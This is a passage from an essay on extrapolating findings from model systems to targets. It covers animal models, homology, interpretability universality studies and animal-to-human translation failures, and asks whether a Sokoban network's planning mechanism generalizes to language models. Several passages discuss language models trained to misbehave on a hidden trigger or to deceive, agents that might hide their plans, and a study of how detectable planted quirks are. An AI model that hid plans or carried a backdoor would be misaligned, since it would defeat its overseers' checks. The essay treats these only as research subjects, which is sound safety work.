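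The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks used this reasoning against much of animal research. They distinguish two uses of an animal model. As a hypothetical analogical model, the animal suggests ideas about people, which researchers must test in some other way. As a causal analogical model, it is supposed to test those ideas, which requires that no differences between animal and person affect the causal process. In *Causal Disanalogy II*, LaFollette and Shanks argue that evolution should lead us to expect such differences, and that toxicology, virology and stroke research have found them. Researchers could learn whether a particular animal is free of them only by studying people. On this view, animals are valuable for discovering hypotheses but not for confirming them. *Evaluating animal models* acknowledges the influence of this division but calls it flawed, and instead offers a classification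 based on scientific practice.

Applied to AI, the argument would imply that game networks can only provide hypotheses. A Sokoban result could give a researcher the idea that another agent stores its next moves in its activations, but it would not make that idea any more likely to be true.

However, requiring that there be no relevant differences is too strict. Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important only if it involves a feature responsible for the causal relation, such as the digestive system when the question is whether a substance is toxic. Even an important difference may change the size of an effect without removing it. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any account of extrapolation must explain how an inference can be justified despite causally relevant differences, and how researchers can judge a source suitable when they know little about the target.

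### Comparative process tracing

Steel argues that researchers can avoid the circle by comparing only part of the process. They first work out the steps from cause to effect in the source. They then compare source and target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. Suppose A causes B, B causes C and C causes D. If any difference at B or C would also show up at D, researchers can compare D alone.

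His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. Scientists knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but had not found this effect in mice. In people, exposure went together with higher rates of cancer, which is weaker evidence because something else could have caused both. An experiment that deliberately exposed people would have been unethical. So are people more like rats or like mice? As Trott reports, Steel reconstructs the answer from comparisons at several stages:

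1. In the first phase of metabolism, the body begins to alter the aflatoxin chemically. This phase is similar in all three species, and if anything faster in mice.
2. In the second phase, mice detoxify the product extremely effectively. Rats and people do not.
3. In the liver cells of living rats, the product that remains binds to DNA at the base guanine.
4. Cells with this damage have unusually many mutations of one kind, in which a guanine–cytosine pair gives way to an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found the effect in living rats, and in bacterial and human cells in the laboratory.
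5. Rats exposed to aflatoxins had the same mutations in activated oncogenes, which are genes that can drive cancer. Unexposed rats did not.

The species differ at the second step, where people resemble rats. The inference didn't require following the whole process in a living person. Substantially less aflatoxin was bound to DNA in rats than in human cells, so the risk measured in rats may be a lower bound on the risk to people.

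However, Trott notes that the last comparison is between living rats and human cells in a dish, so the difference could come from the dish and not the species. The contrast between rats and mice is also less clear than the example suggests, because some studies have found that aflatoxins cause cancer in infant mice. Perhaps it is more useful to compare animals by age and ability to detoxify the poison, with species only a rough guide to these.

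A deeper difficulty, which Steel acknowledges, is that the method is reliable only if researchers correctly identify the points where significant differences are likely. Metabolism was a sensible choice because toxicologists had long experience of species that process chemicals differently. Comparing only D also fails if two earlier differences cancel out, or if the cause can reach its effect by a path that avoids D. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) adds that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and may not hold outside controlled laboratory conditions, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. With aflatoxins, for example, drugs that act on early stages of the process worked in animals but gave people no significant protection in clinical trials.

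It also helped that researchers already knew that people exposed to aflatoxins got more cancer. The rat studies made a causal explanation of that pattern more credible, which is easier than predicting an effect that nobody has observed in the target. A claim that future language model agents will hide their plans would be such a prediction.

Even so, Steel's reply refutes the claim that extrapolation is always circular, because partial knowledge of a target can make a conclusion more probable without making the source redundant. Trott concludes from the book that principled extrapolation is extremely difficult and that many actual extrapolations are probably premature.

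AI researchers have one advantage over toxicologists. They can edit the activations of a language model with published weights as often as they like, so their main obstacles to escaping the circle are cost and not knowing what to look for. The circle is harder to escape for outside researchers who study closed models, and for anyone making claims about models that don't exist yet. In all these cases, Steel would advise starting where a difference is most likely. For planning, one such place is written reasoning, which the Sokoban network lacks.

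### Artificial networks as model organisms

Researchers already use artificial networks in place of animals. Some test artificial agents in virtual environments with tasks from animal psychology, such as whether they treat an object as still existing once it is out of sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that such networks are model organisms in Ankeny and Leonelli's sense. Animals belong to groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits how far a result can extend and what it can be about. Networks share no such history with animals, and researchers only partly understand how networks work, so it is unclear which organisms a network would stand for and in what respects.

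In a 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, Hardalupas concluded that deep networks are better classed as Krogh organisms. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, is that there is no principled basis for projecting results from a network to a definite class of organisms. Researchers use networks to work on a particular problem, and the target is narrow.

Hardalupas wrote about networks as stand-ins for living things. The argument is weaker when one network stands in for another, because the two may share an architecture, a training method or even some training data. But the description still fits game networks well, since researchers choose them for convenience and use them to study one problem. As with the squid, the choice of network is not evidence that a finding generalizes, so researchers need other evidence.

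AI safety researchers use "model organism" to mean several quite different things. In 2026, one researcher proposed on LessWrong, a web forum where many in the field discuss their work, that the field separate these meanings using distinctions from biology.

| Proposed term | Example from biology | Example from AI | Does a Sokoban network fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organism: a system that arose in the normal way | The laboratory mouse | A language model that went through the kind of training AI companies really use | No, because no company trains its language models like this |
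| Knockout, or ablation: a system with something removed, to see what changes | A mouse without a particular gene, whose fur turns from brown to white | A language model trained only on text from before 1930 | Only in comparison with another Sokoban network |
| Disease model, or trait model: a system given a trait so that researchers can study the trait | A mouse strain prone to tumours | A language model trained to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger | Not really, because nobody trained the plan in directly |

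The proposal is useful because each kind of system supports a different inference. Researchers can use a knockout to learn what the missing part normally does. A disease model is informative only if the artificial trait resembles the natural one, and an AI model that researchers have trained to deceive may differ from one that became deceptive on its own. The categories are less distinct in AI than in biology, since companies make deliberate choices about every model they train. But researchers with enough money can reproduce a training process they suspect of causing a problem, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of a species.

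A game network doesn't fit neatly in any row of the table. The last row comes closest, because researchers pick a game that rewards planning and hope that planning will appear. But they reward solved levels, not the plan itself, so the form of the plan is something they discover about training rather than something they design. Retraining the network without its recurrent state would produce a knockout, which would show whether the plan depends on recurrence in Sokoban, but not whether a language model needs recurrence to plan. A game network is better described as a "Krogh organism", a category the proposal doesn't include.

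## When do two organisms, or two networks, share a mechanism?

Unlike flies and cats, a Sokoban network and a language model have no common ancestor. How much this matters depends on what shared ancestry lets biologists infer, and on whether anything that networks share supports the same inferences.

### Inherited and independent similarities

Biologists call a similarity between two species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor. A person's arm and a bat's wing are homologous because they share an inherited arrangement of bones, although people can't fly. In convergence, two species evolve a similar solution independently. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor didn't, so their wings are built differently. Feathers form most of a bird's wing, while a bat stretches skin between its fingers.

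An inherited mechanism comes with its parts already connected, so similarity in one part is a reason to expect similarity in others, including parts nobody has examined. Convergent similarity comes from a shared problem and extends only as far as that problem determines the solution. For example, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately. Both eyes have a lens that focuses an image on a retina, because there are few other ways to get a sharp image. But vertebrate nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot, while octopus nerve fibres leave from the back. Someone who had studied only octopuses could have predicted the vertebrate lens but not the blind spot.

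Cell division is an example of an inherited mechanism. In fission yeast, the gene cdc2 triggers division, and cells without a working copy keep growing but don't divide. *Complementation used to clone a human homologue of the fission yeast cell cycle control gene cdc2* (Lee and Nurse, 1987) describes a search for a human gene that could replace it. Lee and Nurse put a large collection of human genes into yeast cells whose cdc2 gene fails at high temperature, raised the temperature and looked for cells that still formed colonies. One human gene allowed the cells to divide. The protein it encodes is about 63 percent identical to the yeast protein, although the ancestors of yeast and people separated roughly a billion years ago.

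This is much better evidence than a resemblance between two sequences, because the human protein did the job in a living yeast cell, working with the yeast's own proteins. The experiment supports a claim about what one component can do, but it doesn't establish that human cells control division in the same way overall. Human cells have several related proteins that share this job, and they respond to signals from neighbouring cells that yeast never receives.

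The gene for a fly's eye is a harder case. Flies with a damaged copy of the gene *eyeless* have small eyes or none, and mice with a damaged copy of the related gene Pax6 have small eyes too. In *Induction of ectopic eyes by targeted expression of the eyeless gene in Drosophila*, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) switched on *eyeless* in parts of fly larvae that normally become wings, legs and antennae. Eyes with complete sets of light-sensing cells grew there. The mouse gene also made extra eyes grow in flies, and they were compound eyes like a fly's.

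So the mouse gene could start the process, but the fly's other genes determined what the process built. Biologists call this deep homology, in which structures that evolved largely separately, such as compound eyes and camera eyes, depend on regulatory genes inherited from a common ancestor. The experiment doesn't establish that this ancestor had anything like a modern eye, or that flies and mice build their eyes by the same steps. The researchers called *eyeless* the master control gene for eye development. But biologists later found that other genes in the same network can also produce extra eyes in flies, and that *eyeless* does so only in some tissues.

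A claim about planning can be wrong in the same way. Even if a game network and a language model shared a component, the rest of each network might use it to build a quite different mechanism.

### The same rhythm from different circuits

Close ancestry doesn't guarantee identical mechanisms either. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in part of a lobster's stomach, where three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit, varying the types of neuron and the connection strengths, and checked which versions produced a rhythm like the animal's.

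Several hundred thousand of the simulated circuits, or about 2 percent, produced a rhythm like the real lobster's. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different settings. A connection that was strong in one circuit could be weak in another, because other properties compensated. If real lobsters vary like this, a biologist who measures a connection in one animal can't assume it has the same strength in another of the same species, even if the two behave identically.

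These were simulations, so they show how much variation the rhythm could tolerate, not how much lobsters have. They give reason to doubt that circuits with the same rhythm share detailed settings. But all the versions had the same three kinds of neuron, so they leave open whether the circuit's broader design is consistent from one lobster to the next. Two circuits with the same normal rhythm may also respond differently when someone weakens the same connection in both, so an intervention that works on one is weak evidence about the other.

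### What networks share instead of ancestors

Some AI models have ancestors. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so a mechanism in Kimi K3 may well survive in K3.1 Pro because K3.1 Pro started with Kimi K3's parameters. Networks that start from random parameters inherit nothing, so any likeness between them has to come from their architecture, training data, objective or training method.

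A network's architecture, data, objective and training method each limit the solutions it can learn. The architecture makes some operations easy and others awkward. The data contain only certain regularities, and the objective determines which of them are worth learning. The training method then affects which of the remaining solutions the network reaches. The more of these factors two networks share, the stronger the case for expecting the same mechanism. But this is an argument from convergence, which may not extend to every feature. Vertebrate and octopus eyes evolved separately and both have a lens, but only vertebrate eyes have a blind spot. Similarly, some features of a network's solution may be unavoidable while others could easily have been different.

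*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature is something a network detects or represents, and a circuit is a group of connected components that together do a particular job. The evidence came from image classifiers, many of which had curve detectors in their early layers, with similar circuits producing them. The paper suggested that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could catalogue visual features in something like a periodic table. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

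Curves are a favourable example, because nearly every photograph contains them and nearly any image classifier would benefit from detecting them. The equivalent for planning is less clear.

To test universality, researchers also need to decide what counts as the same circuit. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that two attention heads in layer 4 of a language model track noun phrases. Each layer has several attention heads, and their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job in another model. Something more general might carry over, and Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models could correspond. Trott meant them for comparing language models, and most are hard to apply when one of the networks plays Sokoban.

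| Axis | Two components correspond if they | Difficulty with a Sokoban network and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | The job needs a description that covers both pushing boxes and writing code |
| Developmental | appear at the same stage of training | Puzzle levels and text give no common scale for measuring progress |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth | Three layers that run repeatedly don't line up with a long stack of layers |
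| Relational | connect to other components in similar ways | The neighbouring components need counterparts too |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions of the space of parameters or activations | The two spaces have different dimensions |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The others add evidence that two components are alike. Biologists similarly compare nerve cells by gene expression and connections as well as by what they do. When two networks are very different, most of the evidence from the other axes is unavailable, so the comparison depends heavily on how researchers describe the function.

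### Language models from one family

The best evidence for universality in language models comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in several sizes. Its developers also released copies saved during training, so researchers can follow a mechanism as it develops.

Trott's 36 models belong to this family. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model ten English stories and scored each head by its average attention to the previous token. In all four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens of text. The number of training steps alone accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the models' highest scores. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

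The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start, and their locations agreed only weakly across model sizes. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not whether the models used the information from those tokens.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used causal interventions to find what components contributed. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at points across 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were simple enough for small models, such as choosing "are" to follow "The keys on the cabinet". For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when they corrupted everything outside it.

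They examined one task in most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The models did this in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies the remaining name to the output, while others make the repeated name less likely.

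During training, individual heads started and stopped performing these roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion, but the model could still solve the task because other heads did the copying. Once the circuit had formed, the three steps stayed in place for the rest of training, and Tigges and colleagues found broadly the same steps in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. One difference was that the 160-million-parameter model didn't use a type of head that helped larger models detect the repeated name.

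This is good evidence that an algorithm can be more stable than the components that carry it out. But the test was close to the most favourable possible, because the models had the same general design, training data and objective. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied solutions. Planning a long programming job is one such task, whereas choosing between two names leaves little room for variety.

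The search for circuits can also create differences between them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C, and should produce D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, repeated each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, as if they were specialised, but connections from one circuit usually helped with the other kinds of token too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance.

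Even repeated searches with equally common tokens found different circuits in the same model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The researchers compare their main result to degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job. The comparison with Prinz's lobsters is only partial, because those were different circuits, while here the researchers had drawn several diagrams of one network. Before concluding that a game network and a language model plan differently, researchers would have to rule out that they had drawn different diagrams of the same mechanism.

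### One task, several algorithms

Arithmetic is easier to study than language because mathematicians already understand the task completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that can be done in sequence and can all be undone. Turning a clock hand by some number of hours is one example, and the 120 ways of rearranging five cards are another. Given two operations, each network had to name the single operation with the same effect as doing one after the other.

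Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks did this with matrices, which are grids of numbers:

1. The network represents *a* and *b* as matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined operation, ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), and chooses the *c* with the largest sum. The sum is largest when *c* exactly undoes to nothing, that is, when *c* equals *ab*.

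On a clock with *n* hours, the matrices are rotations. The diagonal sum for a candidate *c* is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*), where the whole number *k* sets the frequency. It is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

The researchers tested seven groups and two architectures, with four random starts for each combination, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and across 50 random starts on the card-shuffling task, the networks differed in which sets they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on a common family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they all learn the same features and circuits. They inferred that researchers can't understand how different networks produce a behaviour by analysing only one.

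Even the common family is disputed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the networks for shuffles of five and six cards and reported a different algorithm. On their account, neurons sort shuffles into classes, such as all those that put card 3 in position 5. With five cards, each of the 25 combinations of card and position gives one clue, and together the clues identify the shuffle.

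Both teams had supported their accounts with interventions. In Chughtai's main network, for instance, deleting the most important matrix information from the neurons raised the error from almost zero to above that of random guessing. This showed that the information mattered, but not how the network used it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned, a structure both accounts had missed. This partly reconciles the accounts, because it involves both matrices and the sorting of shuffles.

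Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The new explanation led to a proof that was about three times faster than trying every pair and that guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. The new one may also be incomplete for the other 55 percent. All this work was on networks with a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians fully understand, so a confident account of how a language model plans should meet a high standard.

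Networks that add on a clock challenge universality more directly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms in transformers trained to add on a clock with 59 hours. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm, the Fourier-based method that earlier researchers had found in such networks, then adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply coordinates.

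The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. This happens with 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and with 2 and 8, which add up to 10. Networks that used this method combined several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another.

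The two algorithms predict different outputs. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers multiplied by the circle's frequency, their scores for a candidate answer *c* are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra term makes a Pizza network less confident when *a* and *b* are far apart. In one network whose attention was fixed to treat both numbers equally, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in each main circle's outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with weak attention used Pizza and those with strong attention used Clock, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to Clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in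 circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that a small change of design gives a network a different algorithm for adding two numbers. If it did, extrapolating an algorithm from a Sokoban network to a language model would look hopeless. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained, and analysed neurons of the same frequency together instead of one by one. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, which is the shape that Pizza predicts. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks that they trained themselves, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

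They did find a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Since the disc is a flattened version of the torus, they count both as one family. Much the same team had argued for an even broader unity in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks use a looser version, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only the correct answer fits all the sets well.

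McCracken and colleagues point out that programmers can also implement one algorithm in several ways. This is a fair defence of universality, but a more abstract description fits more networks and is less informative about each one. Knowing that "the network narrows down the candidates" does little to help a researcher decide which activations to edit. For planning, "it represents future actions" might fit both a Sokoban network and a language model, while "it extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets" is far more informative about the Sokoban network and far less likely to apply to the language model.

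### The same behaviour from different training

The arithmetic studies mostly varied the architecture and the random initialization, while *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied the training method. It studied models with planted quirks, which researchers use to test whether interpretability tools can find them. Some models learned false facts about baking cakes, others a preference for Italian food, and others a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

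Szablewski and colleagues made 61 of these models from two small language models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods, which taught the quirk through examples of the behaviour, documents describing it, or pairs of responses with one marked as better. Most methods added the quirk after ordinary training, with or without unrelated data mixed in. The most realistic method included the quirk in the data for a normal stage of training. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might succeed on a model just because the quirk was stronger there.

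They then tried to discover the quirks with four tools, including an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Success varied widely with the training method, although the behaviour was equally strong across methods. The realistic method usually produced some of the models whose quirks were hardest to find. Otherwise, the ranking of methods varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models. The source of the training data also mattered. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data artificially, the quirk became harder to detect.

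The difference was largest when a model learned its quirk by imitation. The researchers trained 96 "student" models on responses from models that already had a quirk or were instructed to display one. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, so it could copy the teacher's behaviour but inherited none of the teacher's parameters. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models and 16.3 percent in students of those models, although the behaviour was again about equally strong in both.

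In biological terms, the models made from one base have a common ancestor, but each acquired its quirk separately after the lineages split, so common ancestry didn't ensure that tools would find the quirk equally well in every model. The underlying mechanisms may have differed, or the same mechanism may have been easier to read in some models than in others. Either possibility is a serious problem for applying methods from game networks to language models, because a probe that finds plans in a network trained by reward might miss equally effective plans in a model that learned to plan from human writing.

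Researchers often check a result by repeating the experiment, but a result that holds up may still depend on the training method. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the cake models with the data in two new orders, and the results hardly changed. A researcher who had run the experiment three times with only one training method would have seen consistent results and might have trusted them too much. Similarly, the Sokoban finding held in networks with different random starts, which rules out luck in the starting parameters but not dependence on the training method.

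The quirks were harmless and the models were small, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and researchers often have no such version of a real model.

### What comparisons between close relatives leave untested

A Sokoban network and a language model agent differ in architecture, data, objective, training method and task. These studies changed only one or two of those at a time, usually by a small amount. Pythia models of different sizes are more like siblings than like a fly and a cat. Studies of planning report differences even between families of language models.

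Size may also affect how well results carry over. Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads agreed more closely between larger models, and connected this to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks become more alike as they grow and learn from more data. If that is right, findings should carry over more easily from one large language model to another. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect the same of findings from the Sokoban network, which is much smaller than the smallest Pythia model and was trained on a single puzzle game.

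Researchers could test in stages whether the Sokoban network's plan representation also appears in systems closer to frontier models. They could train a transformer by reward on the same levels, then train a second transformer to predict written solutions to those levels, and then give a general language model practice on them. If the plan representation disappeared at one stage, they would know which difference to investigate. If it appeared at every stage, extrapolating to frontier models would be much easier to defend.

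The closest counterpart to Lee and Nurse's experiment would be to transplant part of one network into another. In a technique called model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, then test whether the combination still works. This is practical when both networks process the same kind of input. But a planning component from a Sokoban network takes a board as input, and a language model doesn't provide one. Researchers would need to train a connection that turned text into a board and routes back into text, and that connection might do most of the planning itself. The human gene needed no translation because yeast cells already had the machinery to read it.

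## Why do results in animals often fail in people?

A human gene could still trigger cell division in Lee and Nurse's yeast, even though humans and yeast have evolved separately for about a billion years. Mice are much more closely related to us than yeast are, yet most treatments tested in animals never become medicines. Biologists call it a translational failure when a result from laboratory animals doesn't hold in people. Some of these failures come from real differences between species, and others from how researchers ran or reported the animal experiments.

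### How many treatments reach patients

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. For each therapy they looked for the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomized controlled trial (which assigns patients to treatments by chance) and any official approval. Only 14 of the 367 therapies (4 percent) had gained approval. Because development takes years, the paper's main figures cover the 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old.

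| Disease group | Therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomized trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles and skeleton | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

More than half of the therapies were for circulatory diseases, and these lower the overall approval rate. Among the rest, about one in ten gained approval.

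Ineichen and colleagues also counted therapies that researchers had tested in animals whatever the result, so the 5 percent is not the chance that success in animals leads to success in people. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review of responses to the study, describes it that way. Some therapies presumably went no further because they did nothing for the animals, and animal tests are meant to screen out such therapies. Sueur adds that companies also abandon treatments for other reasons, such as lack of money or trouble with manufacturing.

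The same study reports 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people, but this figure can be high even when few therapies are approved. For each of 62 therapies with at least five animal studies, Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of clinical studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results. The pooled ratio was 0.86. A therapy that helped in half of its animal studies and half of its clinical studies would score a perfect 1, even though those results would not convince a regulator.

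The clinical studies also included small pilot studies and case reports. 79 percent of the animal studies and 62 percent of the clinical studies were positive, but only 50 percent of the randomized trials were. Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for this drop. Strict trials and regulators may be rejecting useful treatments, or animal studies and early human studies may share weaknesses, such as a lack of randomization, that lead both to the same wrong conclusions. They lean towards the second explanation, partly because fewer treatments remain as the studies become more rigorous.

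The success rate also depends on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed up small-rodent studies of acute injuries and found 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had a known outcome. Regulators had approved three as new drugs for the condition tested, four more with caveats, and 29 for some other condition. The success rate is 4 percent on the strictest count and 43 percent on the loosest. The loosest count is too generous because it includes drugs such as minocycline, an antibiotic, and statins, which lower cholesterol.

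### A thousand treatments for stroke

Most strokes happen when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) searched the literature for anything that researchers had tried against the resulting damage. Of the 1,026 treatments, 912 had been tested only in animals, 97 in both animals and people, and 17 only in people.

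The 114 treatments that reached patients had not clearly worked better in animals than those that never left the laboratory. In animals with damage to one region of the brain, they reduced the damage by 31 percent on average, compared with 24 percent for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. For about half of the 114, the first report of use in patients came before the first report of this kind of animal test, so doctors chose to try those treatments without such results to guide them.

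Better selection might not have been enough, however. A drug called NXY-059 reduced the damage in animals by 43 percent on average and met all ten of the reviewers' criteria for broad testing, including tests in more than one species and in old or diseased animals. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* found 46 large trials of treatments meant to protect the brain. The treatment made no significant difference in 43 of them, and patients who received it did worse in two. The only trial in which they did better tested NXY-059, and a larger trial failed to confirm that result.

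The clot-dissolving drug t-PA did worse than average in animals. It improved the outcome in 52 of 101 comparisons (51 percent), compared with 62 percent for all treatments. Yet t-PA helps patients, and *Promising Cerebral Blood Flow Enhancers in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes restoring blood flow as the only established effective treatment for this kind of stroke. Ranking drugs by their average results in animals would have put one that failed in patients above t-PA.

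### Weak experiments and missing results

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The standard mouse for studying it carries 23 copies of a mutated human gene called SOD1 and lives about 134 days. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened these mice's lives. Only one of the treatments, riluzole, had helped patients, and it gave them perhaps two more months.

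In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (2008), Scott, Kranz and colleagues reported testing more than 70 drugs on these mice and finding none that worked. To learn why other laboratories had done better, they used a computer to repeatedly draw imaginary "treatment" and "control" groups from the records of more than 2,000 untreated mice. With four mice per group, average survival differed between the groups by more than 5 percent in 58 percent of these imaginary studies, although no mouse had received a drug.

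Some mice had died of infections or injuries instead of ALS, and others had lost copies of the gene and lived longer. Excluding these mice lowered the rate of false effects to 36 percent. Littermates also tended to die at similar ages, and splitting them evenly between the groups lowered the rate to 30 percent. With all these precautions and at least 24 mice per group, the rate fell almost to zero, but most published studies had used five to ten. Scott and colleagues calculated that 69 of 81 published effects were no larger than this kind of noise could produce.

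They then repeated several well-known studies with larger, matched groups.

| Drug | Published increase in survival (mice treated) | Increase in the retest (mice per group) |
|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% (28) | 1.9% (40) |
| Celecoxib | 25% (28) | 0.5% (90) |
| Creatine | 19.8% (12) | 0.7% (40) |
| Minocycline | 15.8% (7) | −0.6% (48) |
| Riluzole | 10.4% (8) | 2.0% (40) |

None of the differences in the retests was statistically significant. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline also failed in patients, so for these three drugs, properly run mouse tests matched the results in people. The earlier studies had not established that the drugs worked in mice, so the failures in patients did not show that mouse results fail to carry over to people.

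Riluzole fits this account less well, because it does help patients slightly. Scott and colleagues suggest that its effect in mice may be too small to detect. If it lengthened their lives by only 1 percent, even groups of more than 50 mice would be too small to show it. They also raise the possibility that 23 copies of the gene make the disease so aggressive that only drugs that act directly on SOD1 can work. In that case, a drug's failure in these mice would be weak evidence that it will fail in patients.

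*Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective reporting are unlikely to explain all the positive results. It proposes that the mouse may be a good model only of ALS caused by SOD1 mutations, which account for about 3 percent of cases. In Ankeny and Leonelli's terms, researchers may have given the mouse too wide a representational scope.

Selective publication makes weak experiments more misleading. If 20 laboratories test a useless drug, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, on average one will find a benefit. If the other 19 don't publish, the literature will contain a single encouraging study. *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* examined 105 papers on ALS and found that 100 reported a significant main result, while 99 included no calculation of how many animals they needed. Small experiments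 should often miss real effects, so a 95 percent success rate suggests that many negative results are missing.

### Animals with a different illness

Even a careful animal experiment can mislead if the animals' condition differs from that of patients. Researchers have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other diseases. Animals may also be treated sooner. Ineichen and colleagues cite a review of cardiac arrest in which animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. A drug that works only in the first ten minutes might be equally effective in animals and people but still fail in every human trial because ambulances can't arrive in time.

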